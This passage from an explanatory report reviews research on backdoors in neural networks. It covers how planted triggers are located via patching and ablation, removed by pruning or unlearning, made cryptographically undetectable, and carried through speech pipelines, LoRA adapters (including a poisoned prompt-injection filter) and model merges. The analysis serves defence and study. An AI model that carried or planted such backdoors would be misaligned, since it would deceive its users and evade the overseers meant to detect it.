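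Shared mistakes like these lead to common-mode failures. The common cause can also be physical. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had worked on N-version programming since the 1970s, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They said its student programmers had used a casual process with too little testing, the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

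In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group had tested it on 20 other programs and rejected it, as Knight and Leveson had.

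This answer seems good, partly because Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions did not fail independently, not that N-version programming was useless. In their experiment, the average version failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, so voting cut failures about eighteenfold. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of cases, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

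For the most critical systems, more testing may not show whether failures are independent. Failures that could destroy an airliner must occur with a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low probabilities.

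The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to the method, and that people have started experimenting with it now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, they could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Perrow's warning about tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however many safety devices they contain. First, their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily observe. Second, they are tightly coupled, which means that each step follows quickly from the one before, in a fixed order, and operators cannot pause the process or improvise a substitute for a failed part.

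A nuclear power plant has both properties. Small failures will eventually combine in a way no one foresaw, and the trouble will spread before operators understand it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

If Perrow is right, slack between modules is valuable. A company that pays invoices once a week has several days to notice a forged one, and it would lose that time if it paid them automatically within a second.

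But barriers can make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The metal was part of a safety feature that the builders had added late in the project.

Rushby describes a similar problem with giving each aircraft function its own computer. Thrust and pitch (the angle of the nose) both affect speed and height, but largely for historical reasons, the autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, so each keeps disturbing what the other is meant to hold steady. Attempts to fix this have helped produce a confusing variety of control modes, and investigators have attributed numerous fatal crashes to such confusion.

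Provos and colleagues say that splitting OpenSSH, by contrast, made its existing code simpler and easier to audit, because they had to clean up the interfaces between its parts. The split did add about 3,000 lines of code to the existing 44,000.

The difference may lie in where the designers put the barrier. OpenSSH's network process needs the monitor for only a few operations, whereas the autopilot and autothrottle constantly control the same motion of the aircraft. A barrier between parts that need each other all the time either interferes with their work or has so many openings that it contains very little.

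### How AI architectures compare

The table below applies the four conditions to four common kinds of AI system, based only on how each is built. A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token. A mixture of experts is usually a transformer in which some layers are made up of experts and a router.

| Condition | Dense transformer | Mixture of experts | Pipeline of models | Team of agents |
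|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty part cannot change the boundary | Not met. Every layer adds to a residual stream that all later layers read. | Not met. The router chooses experts but does not check their output, and an expert's output can influence routing in later layers. | Met if each model runs as a separate program with fixed weights. | Met if outside software sets the agents' permissions. Not met if agents can edit each other's instructions, tools or files. |
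| The interface is narrow enough to check | Not met. Layers exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. | Not met. An expert's output is as wide as the residual stream. | Met if a model passes on a label or a score. Hard to meet if it passes on free text. | Hard to meet, because messages are usually free text and can contain instructions. |
| Failures are independent | Not met. One training run sets all the weights. | Not met. The experts usually train together and share the other layers. | Possible if the models have different training data and origins. | Possible if the agents use different models. Not met if they share a base model. |
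| There is a clean state to restart from | Only for the model as a whole, and only if the saved weights are sound. | Mostly for the model as a whole. Operators could reload one expert, but the others trained alongside it. | Yes, for each model separately, if its saved copy is sound. | Yes, for each agent, but shared files, memories and old messages can bring the fault back. |

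## Where in a trained network does a backdoor live?

Someone who suspects a backdoor in a neural network may not know where to look for it, whereas an engineer with a faulty driver knows which program to restart. Nobody has sorted the network's billions of weights into parts, and it isn't obvious that training does so either.

### Does ordinary training produce modules?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated this as a question about graphs. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is not zero. The larger the weight, ignoring its sign, the stronger the line. An algorithm divides the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, and a score called the normalized cut measures how well the division works:

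$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strength of all the connections at each of the group's neurons. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, and a score of zero means the groups are completely separate.

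*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same score, gives an early answer in its title. Pruning means deleting the weights or neurons that a network seems to need least. But a network can be more modular than expected and still have far too many connections between its groups to confine a fault to one of them.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a measure that makes this easier to judge. They squared every weight in a layer and worked out what share of the total lay inside clusters:

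$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

If weights were spread evenly over two equal clusters, $C$ would be 0.5. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gave 0.6, so a typical weight inside a cluster was only about 22% larger than one between clusters ($\sqrt{0.6/0.4}\approx1.22$). That difference is much too small for Simon's theory to apply.

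The researchers then rewarded networks during training for a high $C$. A small transformer learned a simple arithmetic task perfectly even though every component had split into completely separate clusters, so training can produce modules when it rewards them. But the clusters were no more specialised than before. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the network trained without the reward showed the same kind of specialisation. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised, and the modular version performed worse.

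A circuit is the part of a network that a particular behaviour depends on. Modular training made circuits smaller, and without it the CIFAR-10 circuits had 61% more parameters on average. Smaller circuits should make a backdoor easier to trace. But if clusters don't correspond to functions, we could know which cluster holds a backdoor and still have little idea what else removing it would break.

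Most searches for backdoors examine parts that the architecture defines, such as layers and attention heads. Each transformer layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which, unlike the attention heads, processes the vector at each token position separately.

### How to trace a behaviour to a part

The standard method is activation patching. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used it on a model that switches from English to French when it sees a trigger. It takes three runs:

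1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger, and save the activations of every part.
2. Run it again with the trigger destroyed, so that the model carries on in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one part's activation with the one saved from the first run.

If the third run moves back towards French, that part carries some of the backdoor's signal. To measure how far it moves, the researchers took the average score the model gives to a set of French words and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. If $D$ is this difference, then

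$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{destroyed}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{destroyed}}}.$$

For example, if $D$ is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it, and 2 after patching one attention head, that head recovers half of the effect.

In ablation, the researcher instead leaves the trigger in the prompt and disables one part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero. If the backdoor stops working, either it needed that part or the ablation damaged something more general. Patching and ablation can disagree. If two attention heads carry the same signal, patching either one may restore the behaviour, while ablating either one leaves the backdoor working.

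The result can also depend on how the researcher destroys the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring the vector at the last token position in layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they had replaced the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they had replaced it with common English words. The noise had often made the model produce garbage, which probably stopped later layers from using the restored signal. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

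### Thirty-two attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They did this by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which were poisoned. The first backdoor made the model label world news as sport, the second made it refuse every request, and the third made it comply with harmful requests.

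To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger. They then inserted that average into runs without the trigger, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the attacker's response became. Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on prompts with the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

| Model and backdoor | No heads ablated | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
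|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

Ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads (32 of roughly 1,000) produced the headline result, a drop of over 90% in attack success, in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the refusal backdoor worked better with 32 heads ablated than with 16.

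Yu and colleagues had more success with a single vector, the sum of the 32 heads' average outputs. Subtracting it from the residual stream at one well-chosen layer brought attack success below 5% for all three backdoors in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, attack success fell to 0%, 25% and 56%. Adding the vector to prompts without a trigger set off the backdoor in 27% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and backdoor. Vectors made from random heads had little effect, so the chosen heads carry something specific to the backdoor. As with the bank's tampered adapter, a change at one layer was enough to alter the whole answer.

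*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger effects from single heads in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The researchers made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of zeroing it. In the layers that mattered most, disabling one head this way cut attack success by 38.2% to 60.2% across three triggers, two of which the researchers had added themselves. For the original trigger, the reduction was 39.8% to 43.2%.

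Any three of these percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be each head's separate share of the backdoor. Either the heads depend on each other, or disabling any of them disturbs the whole layer. In Yu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model, however, disabling the top one or two heads had no effect on a backdoor with nearly the same trigger phrase. The two backdoors produced different responses and the teams disabled heads differently, so a figure for how concentrated a backdoor is in one model may not apply even to another copy of that model.

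### Following one trigger through 32 layers

Kulumba and colleagues studied Gaperon-8B, one of a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. Its French trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) and works 98.9% of the time.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger into the vector at the last token position. The effect is spread across many heads, with none accounting for more than about 3% of it and the top ten together accounting for only 20–25%. The model seems to recognise each of the trigger's three words separately and then check that all three are present. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time when its words were in four other orders, and 70% of the time when they were fully reversed, but shuffling the tokens within and between words nearly always broke it.

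The signal then stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, where no MLP adds anything to it. The last layer's MLP converts it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect, far more than any other part.

The network detects the trigger near its bottom layer, and the backdoor acts mainly at the very top. The stream that every layer shares connects the two steps. A defender who treated layers as modules would find this backdoor in several of them.

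The signal is also hard to recognise as it passes through the network. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English from a layer's activations. Between layers 17 and 26, these classified the triggered prompts as English, although the signal that would soon produce French was already present. The researchers suggest that the signal lies in a direction at right angles to the one that normally represents French. This is plausible but not certain, because they could not find a stable direction for French in most of those layers.

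Yu and colleagues' classifiers, however, recognised triggered prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. They learned from labelled examples of triggered prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger won't have. Such a defender can look only for signs of the bad behaviour itself, and in Gaperon those signs were absent through much of the network.

Corrupting the vector at the last token position stopped the backdoor almost completely at every layer the researchers tried. But a transformer predicts the next token from that vector, so corrupting it also interferes with everything else the model is doing, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. The position is therefore less of a weak point than the researchers' term "bottleneck" suggests.

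### Heads that do two jobs

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether a language-switching trigger forms its own circuits or uses ones the model already has. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which also contain a German trigger.

For each language, they made two lists of ten attention heads. The first contained the heads that responded most strongly to the real trigger, compared with fake triggers made of other Latin words. The second contained the heads that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text with no trigger. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads across the two. If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

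The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads appeared on both lists. Lists drawn at random would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, so the backdoor probably did not create these heads.

If a backdoor relies on components that also serve an ordinary function, removing it may damage that function. Lasnier and colleagues found that ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger. In the two larger models, ablation made almost no difference for French, with or without the trigger. The researchers' explanation is that these models learned so much French that they have more than one way to produce it. If so, the backdoor could still work after a defender deleted the highest-ranked heads.

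This study and the circuit study cover the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same French trigger, but highlight different parts of the model. One reason is that Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so they could not have picked out the last layer's MLP. Yu and colleagues also ranked only heads. Earlier, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* that the early-layer MLPs and the initial step that turns tokens into vectors mattered most. Backdoors may be in different places in different models (one can be in a separate memory module, if the model has one), but some of the disagreement comes from which parts the researchers examined.

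### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning defences rely on a backdoor having its own neurons. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg observed that some neurons in backdoored networks were nearly inactive on ordinary inputs but active on triggered ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore run ordinary inputs through the network and delete the neurons that stay nearly inactive.

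The same researchers then designed an attack to defeat the pruning defence by training the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. They responded to this attack by fine-tuning the network on clean data after pruning it. The Gaperon results suggest that such overlap can also arise without the attacker aiming for it, since Gaperon's developers weren't trying to get past a pruning defence.

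Repairing a part may do less damage than deleting it. Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole modules with much simpler matrices that kept only the main patterns in their activations, and could remove, insert or modify a backdoor this way. Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, first located the modules that passed on the trigger's effect in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They then made small corrections to the most influential ones, and report that this greatly reduced the malicious responses while preserving normal behaviour. (Other methods decide during training where unwanted behaviour will end up.)

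### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

All such results depend on how researchers decide that a backdoor is gone. In 2026 an independent researcher repeated Yu and colleagues' experiments on the refusal backdoor and got broadly similar attack success rates. But these rates count only the exact response "I am sorry. I can not help with that." If a model outputs "We are sorry" instead, the backdoor counts as removed.

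The researcher used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked a sample by hand. With 32 heads ablated, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered requests, so the apparent success rate of about 30% was really about 1%.

Subtracting the vector seemed at first to remove 95% of the refusal backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5. The researcher recalculated both figures by comparing the share of good answers after subtraction with the share expected from the same model without a trigger. In Llama-2 these shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, so subtraction had restored 46% of the good answers. In Qwen2.5 it had restored 28%.

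Attack success rate was also too narrow a measure for choosing the layer. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest rate, but about 70% of the answers were then the same slightly shorter refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

As the researcher ablated more heads, both models also gave worse answers to prompts without the trigger and began to refuse harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, this started when two heads were ablated, before the backdoor had weakened at all.

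The re-evaluation covers only the refusal backdoor, so it doesn't overturn the two reductions of over 90%, which involved the other backdoors. But those figures have a similar weakness, because attack success also falls if the model answers triggered requests with gibberish. A drop in attack success alone therefore doesn't show that the model was repaired.

### Backdoors that overlap with each other

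Overlap makes it harder to remove a backdoor without damaging ordinary functions, but overlap between backdoors can help a defender.

Lin and colleagues added two backdoors of their own to a suspect model, both with harmless responses. During this training they also pushed the last layer's activations for the two new triggers closer together. The attacker's trigger, which was not used in the training, ended up in the same cluster and began to produce the harmless response too. They then fine-tuned the model to respond normally to the two triggers they had added. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed within half a percentage point. In Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at about 90%.

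The original backdoor also moved when the researchers added their own. The layer most important to it changed from layer 18 to layer 4. Ablating one head in layer 4 now cut the original trigger's success by 94% on average, compared with 40% before. A map of a backdoor may therefore be out of date once someone fine-tunes the model again.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in six models from three families. The researchers gave the models up to eight backdoors, then trained them to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing either the German backdoor or one that changed the output to capitals also suppressed the French backdoor. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. The rewording objection applies less here, because the researchers checked which language the model wrote in, not whether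 it produced a particular sentence.

But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. So a defender who plants a few backdoors and then removes them can't assume that this has also removed an unknown one.

### What a search cannot find

Every method so far relies on the backdoor leaving a trace that an inspector could find with enough effort. An attacker who controls more than the training data may be able to plant a backdoor that leaves no such trace.

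TrojanNet hides one network inside another's weights. In their normal order, the weights perform a harmless task, but rearranging them according to a secret key produces a second network that does something else. The hidden network has no location of its own because both networks use the same weights. Guo, Wu and Weinberger, who introduced TrojanNet in 2020, proved that detecting the hidden network without the key is computationally infeasible. However, software has to rearrange the weights before the hidden network can run, so a defender could look for that software instead.

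In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe two ways to plant a backdoor, both secure under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. In the first, the attacker modifies a model so that it misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Someone who can query the model but not see inside it cannot feasibly find such an input. In the second, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, and even an inspector who can see all the weights cannot distinguish the result from a model without the backdoor. The second proof applies to a simple type of model that uses random features, not to language models. Draguns and colleagues later built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

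It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes defences that remove backdoors without detecting them first.

Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the responses attached to the poisoned examples. If the attack works, the model responds as intended to triggers that were not in the training data. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, training cannot plant it.

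Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, and a hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models got about 86–94% of new inputs right, and the defender's got about 85–93%. With the hard rule, both did no better than a coin toss, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

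The argument looks sound for the attacks it covers, but it is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor, and the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to obtain these from the backdoored models with an existing search tool. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but most attempts failed when the trigger required ten phrases to appear together.

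The argument also excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. A company that trains a model on text from the web mostly faces the kind of attacker Kaneko considers. If it downloads a finished model from a stranger, the argument gives it no assurance, because the stranger could have set the weights in any way.

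## Does a poisoned component infect the system it is built into?

People who download a component from a stranger usually connect it to other components and often train some of those further. A backdoor in the downloaded component may still work in the new system, or it may fail because the parts around it have changed.

### A typewriter click in a speech pipeline

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this on a speech language model, which takes a recording and answers written questions about it. The model has three components. An audio encoder called WavLM turns the recording into a series of vectors. A small network, the connector, converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts. The language model, TinyLlama, writes the answer. The researchers froze its 1.1 billion parameters, so training changed the language model only through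 an attached LoRA adapter.

The system can transcribe speech and name the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The trigger was a typewriter click, 220 milliseconds long and as loud as the average recording. The researchers added it to 5% of the training recordings to attack transcription, or 7.5% to attack another task, and changed the correct answers for those recordings to wrong ones. Depending on the attack, the click was meant to make the model transcribe the speech as "This is a malicious sentence" or describe the speaker as angry, female or 25 years old. A single click was enough for emotion, gender and age, but transcription needed clicks throughout the recording because each one affected only the nearby part of the transcript.

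When all three components trained on the poisoned data, the attacks succeeded on 94–99% of triggered recordings, and the system stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary ones. With wav2vec 2.0 as the encoder instead of WavLM, the attack on age succeeded only 52% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments on the transcription and emotion backdoors:

- They took one component from a clean system, froze it, and trained the other two on poisoned data.
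- They trained one component on poisoned data, with the other two taken from a clean system and frozen.
- They took one component from the fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data. This is the closest to what happens when a developer builds a downloaded component into a new product.

The last two columns of the table give the attack success rate as a percentage.

| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Transcription | Emotion |
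|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Poisoned | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Poisoned | Clean, frozen | Poisoned | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean, frozen | 97.2 | 84.0 |
| Poisoned | Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Clean, frozen | Poisoned | Clean, frozen | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Clean, frozen | Clean, frozen | Poisoned | 0.0 | 57.1 |
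| Reused from poisoned system | Trained on clean data | Trained on clean data | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Trained on clean data | Reused from poisoned system | Trained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Trained on clean data | Trained on clean data | Reused from poisoned system | 0.0 | 17.2 |

Keeping one component clean gave almost no protection, since the attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time. This was true even when the clean component was the connector, although all the language model's information about the recording passes through it. The connector is designed to pass on the encoder's output, and it passed on the click too.

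The encoder alone could carry either backdoor, with success rates of 95.9% and 90.1%, but the language model alone could not learn the transcription backdoor at all. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this is because the encoder produces all the system's information about the sound, while the language model only puts that information into words. A clean encoder hardly reacted to the click, but the connector and language model together still learned to use what little of it came through.

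A difference of a few points between two rows of the emotion figures probably means little. Accuracy on ordinary recordings ranged from 46% to 71% across the ten set-ups, and the test recordings came from only about nine actors.

### Chance and the reused components

Reusing a poisoned component was much less dangerous. No reused component carried over the transcription backdoor, and only the encoder clearly carried over the emotion backdoor.

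The other two emotion figures, 19.1% and 17.2%, are consistent with a weak remnant of the backdoor but are not good evidence of one. Both are close to 16.7%, the share of recordings that a model guessing at random among the six emotions would call angry. They are higher than the trained systems' ordinary mistakes would produce if those mistakes were spread evenly over the five wrong emotions. The system with the reused connector named the right emotion for 69.2% of ordinary recordings, so it would call only about 6% of the non-angry recordings angry. The same calculation gives about 9% for the system with the reused language model. However, real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly, and a loud click might make any speaker sound angrier.

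In two rows of the table, the encoder is poisoned and the other two components have seen only clean data, but the transcription attack succeeds 95.9% of the time in one and never in the other. The two rows differ in the order of training. In the successful case, the encoder learned the backdoor while attached to the connector and language model it would later work with, so it could learn exactly which output would make them write the malicious sentence. In the failed case, the connector and language model were trained afterwards and learned their own way of processing the encoder's output.

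This suggests that a developer who downloads an encoder is safer after retraining the components that use its output. But the reused encoder came from a system in which all three components had learned the backdoor together, so the encoder may have held only part of it. If an encoder had learned the whole backdoor by itself, the backdoor might be more likely to work in a new system.

The zeros for transcription also come from a strict measure. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the malicious sentence exactly, so a garbled transcript would have counted as a failed attack.

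### Why only the emotion backdoor survived

Fortier and colleagues also reused poisoned encoders for the gender and age backdoors, and both attacks failed. To find where the backdoors disappeared, they took 100 test recordings for each task, with and without the click. They compared the vectors at two points in the pipeline using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

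The click clearly changed the poisoned encoder's output. The similarity between paired vectors was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After a connector trained on clean data, the paired vectors were almost identical for transcription, gender and age. For emotion the similarity was 0.93, so some of the change remained. The connector had removed most of the signal before it could reach the language model.

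The researchers argue that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's answer plainly contradicts the right one. A recording has one correct transcript, and the speaker's gender is usually obvious. Emotion is more ambiguous, and even the clean system identified it correctly only about 61% of the time. A frightened voice could plausibly be an angry one, so clean training does less to steer the system away from "angry".

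This explanation fits the results, but only one of the four backdoors survived, so other differences between the tasks could also be responsible. The clean training data contained no clicks, so the connector can't have learned directly that the attacker's answer to a triggered recording was wrong. More likely, it learned to use the features of the encoder's output that helped with the clean task and discard the rest, including most of what the click had changed. If so, the ambiguity of emotions might matter because the connector has to keep a wider range of features to recognize them.

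### Poisoned recordings that did not stand out

The same study tested a defence called activation clustering. It assumes that the model labels a recording "angry" for different reasons when the recording contains the trigger and when the speaker is actually angry, so the activations should differ. A defender takes all the training examples with one label, sorts their activations into two groups, and expects one group to contain the poisoned examples.

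This failed for all four tasks. In the transcription, emotion and age attacks, the two groups mostly separated men from women. In the age attack, for example, one group was 98% male and 35% poisoned. The encoder serves several tasks, so its vectors contain a lot of information about the speaker, and gender was a stronger feature than the backdoor.

Sorting the recordings into four groups instead of two did isolate the poisoned ones. But the researchers found that number by trial and error, using their knowledge of which recordings were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge wouldn't know how many groups to use or which one to delete. In the emotion attack, another group consisted mostly of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", which would look just as suspicious as the poisoned one.

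### Backdoors in adapters

An adapter is much easier to share than a speech encoder. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters and that people often use them after only a quick check.

Lelle trained adapters that turn a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs designed to hijack a model. The clean training set had 546 examples. With 25 poisoned examples added, the filter let through every injection that began with a citation of a particular internet standard, and still classified about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but a 7-billion-parameter model needed about 15 for the attack to work nearly every time.

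A defender can look for such a backdoor by adding various phrases to the start of prompts and watching for unusual changes in the answers. This test also worked, without adjustment, on the larger model and on a model from another family. Lelle also found a statistic of the adapter's weights that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on the small model, but it was only slightly better than chance on the larger one. A weight scanner that works for one base model may therefore need recalibrating for another.

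People who generate images often load several adapters at once, such as one for an object and another for a style. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive when adapters are combined. One of their adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a car when the prompt asked for a car, but a cat when it asked for a "cool car". Others imitated an artistic style but produced violent or otherwise disturbing images when given a trigger phrase.

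Adapters trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way responded to the trigger only about 5% of the time, because "car" and "cool car" are so close in meaning that the adapter had trouble distinguishing them. A training method designed to overcome this raised the rate to 99.8%. The table shows the results of stacking these adapters.

| Adapters loaded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object backdoor, attack success (%) | 99.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 91.6 |
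| Style backdoor, attack success (%) | 81.4 | 77.2 | 68.7 | 65.5 |

Stacking clearly didn't contain the backdoors. But every adapter in the stack was backdoored, so the experiment shows how much several backdoors interfere with each other, not how well harmless adapters dilute a single bad one. The adapters also interfered with each other's normal work. With four loaded, a score for how well images matched ordinary prompts fell from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. Some of the fall in attack success may just be due to worse images.

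Lyu and colleagues suggest one way to detect such an adapter. In the original model, "car" and "cool car" have similar internal representations. An ordinary adapter hardly changes that, but with the backdoored adapter the similarity collapsed. This method requires the defender to think of testing the word "cool".

Confining adapters to separate parts of a model can help a backdoor survive when they are merged. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack in which the backdoored adapter changed only the feed-forward layers (the MLPs) and a harmless adapter for answering common-sense questions changed only the attention layers. The merged model kept both the skill and the backdoor, and its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the harmless adapter's alone. Weak interference between modules is usually an advantage, but here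 it kept the merger from overwriting the backdoor, because the two adapters changed different weights.

### Merging whole models

Developers can also merge complete models that started from the same pre-trained one. If $\theta_0$ is the list of pre-trained weights and $\Delta_i$ is the change that contributor $i$ made by fine-tuning, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\Delta_i.$$

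The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are usually well below 1. One common method sets them all to 0.3, so the merged model contains only 30% of each contributor's change, including any backdoor.

This dilution greatly weakens ordinary backdoors. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, one of which contained a backdoor. A standard backdoor worked on every triggered image before the merger and on at most 5% afterwards. The most persistent of four existing attacks worked on at most 29% after the merger.

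The researchers then designed an attack for merging. The attacker contributed only one model and did not know the other contributors' tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. After merging, the attack still succeeded 97–100% of the time on the attacker's own task. It also worked on tasks supplied by honest contributors. For example, a backdoored model for recognising everyday objects could make the merged model read other traffic signs as stop signs in 93–99% of cases. The attack changed average accuracy on ordinary images by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

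Part of this attack doesn't depend on the poisoned weights. The trigger alone, without the backdoor training, fooled merged models between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the task and merging method. It exploited a weakness in the pre-trained model that all the contributors had started from. Dilution can't remove this weakness, because the merged model contains the pre-trained weights at full strength. Adding more unpoisoned models helped a little. On the attacker's own task, the full attack's success rate fell from 100% with two merged models to 92.5% with eight.

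Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, found that an attack not designed for merging could also survive it. They merged six models, two of them backdoored. With the best merging method available, attack success remained above 70% on the tasks of the two backdoored models, and it rose on some tasks whose own models were clean. They used a different attack from the ordinary backdoors in *BadMerging*, made specifically for vision transformers, and backdoored a third of the models instead of a sixth, which may explain why the results differ. A low merging coefficient therefore helps against careless attacks but doesn't guarantee protection. Yang and colleagues also propose a defence that resets suspicious weights to their pre-trained values, but it reduced attack success by only a further 2 to 10 percentage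 points and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

### Breaking a backdoor by swapping parts

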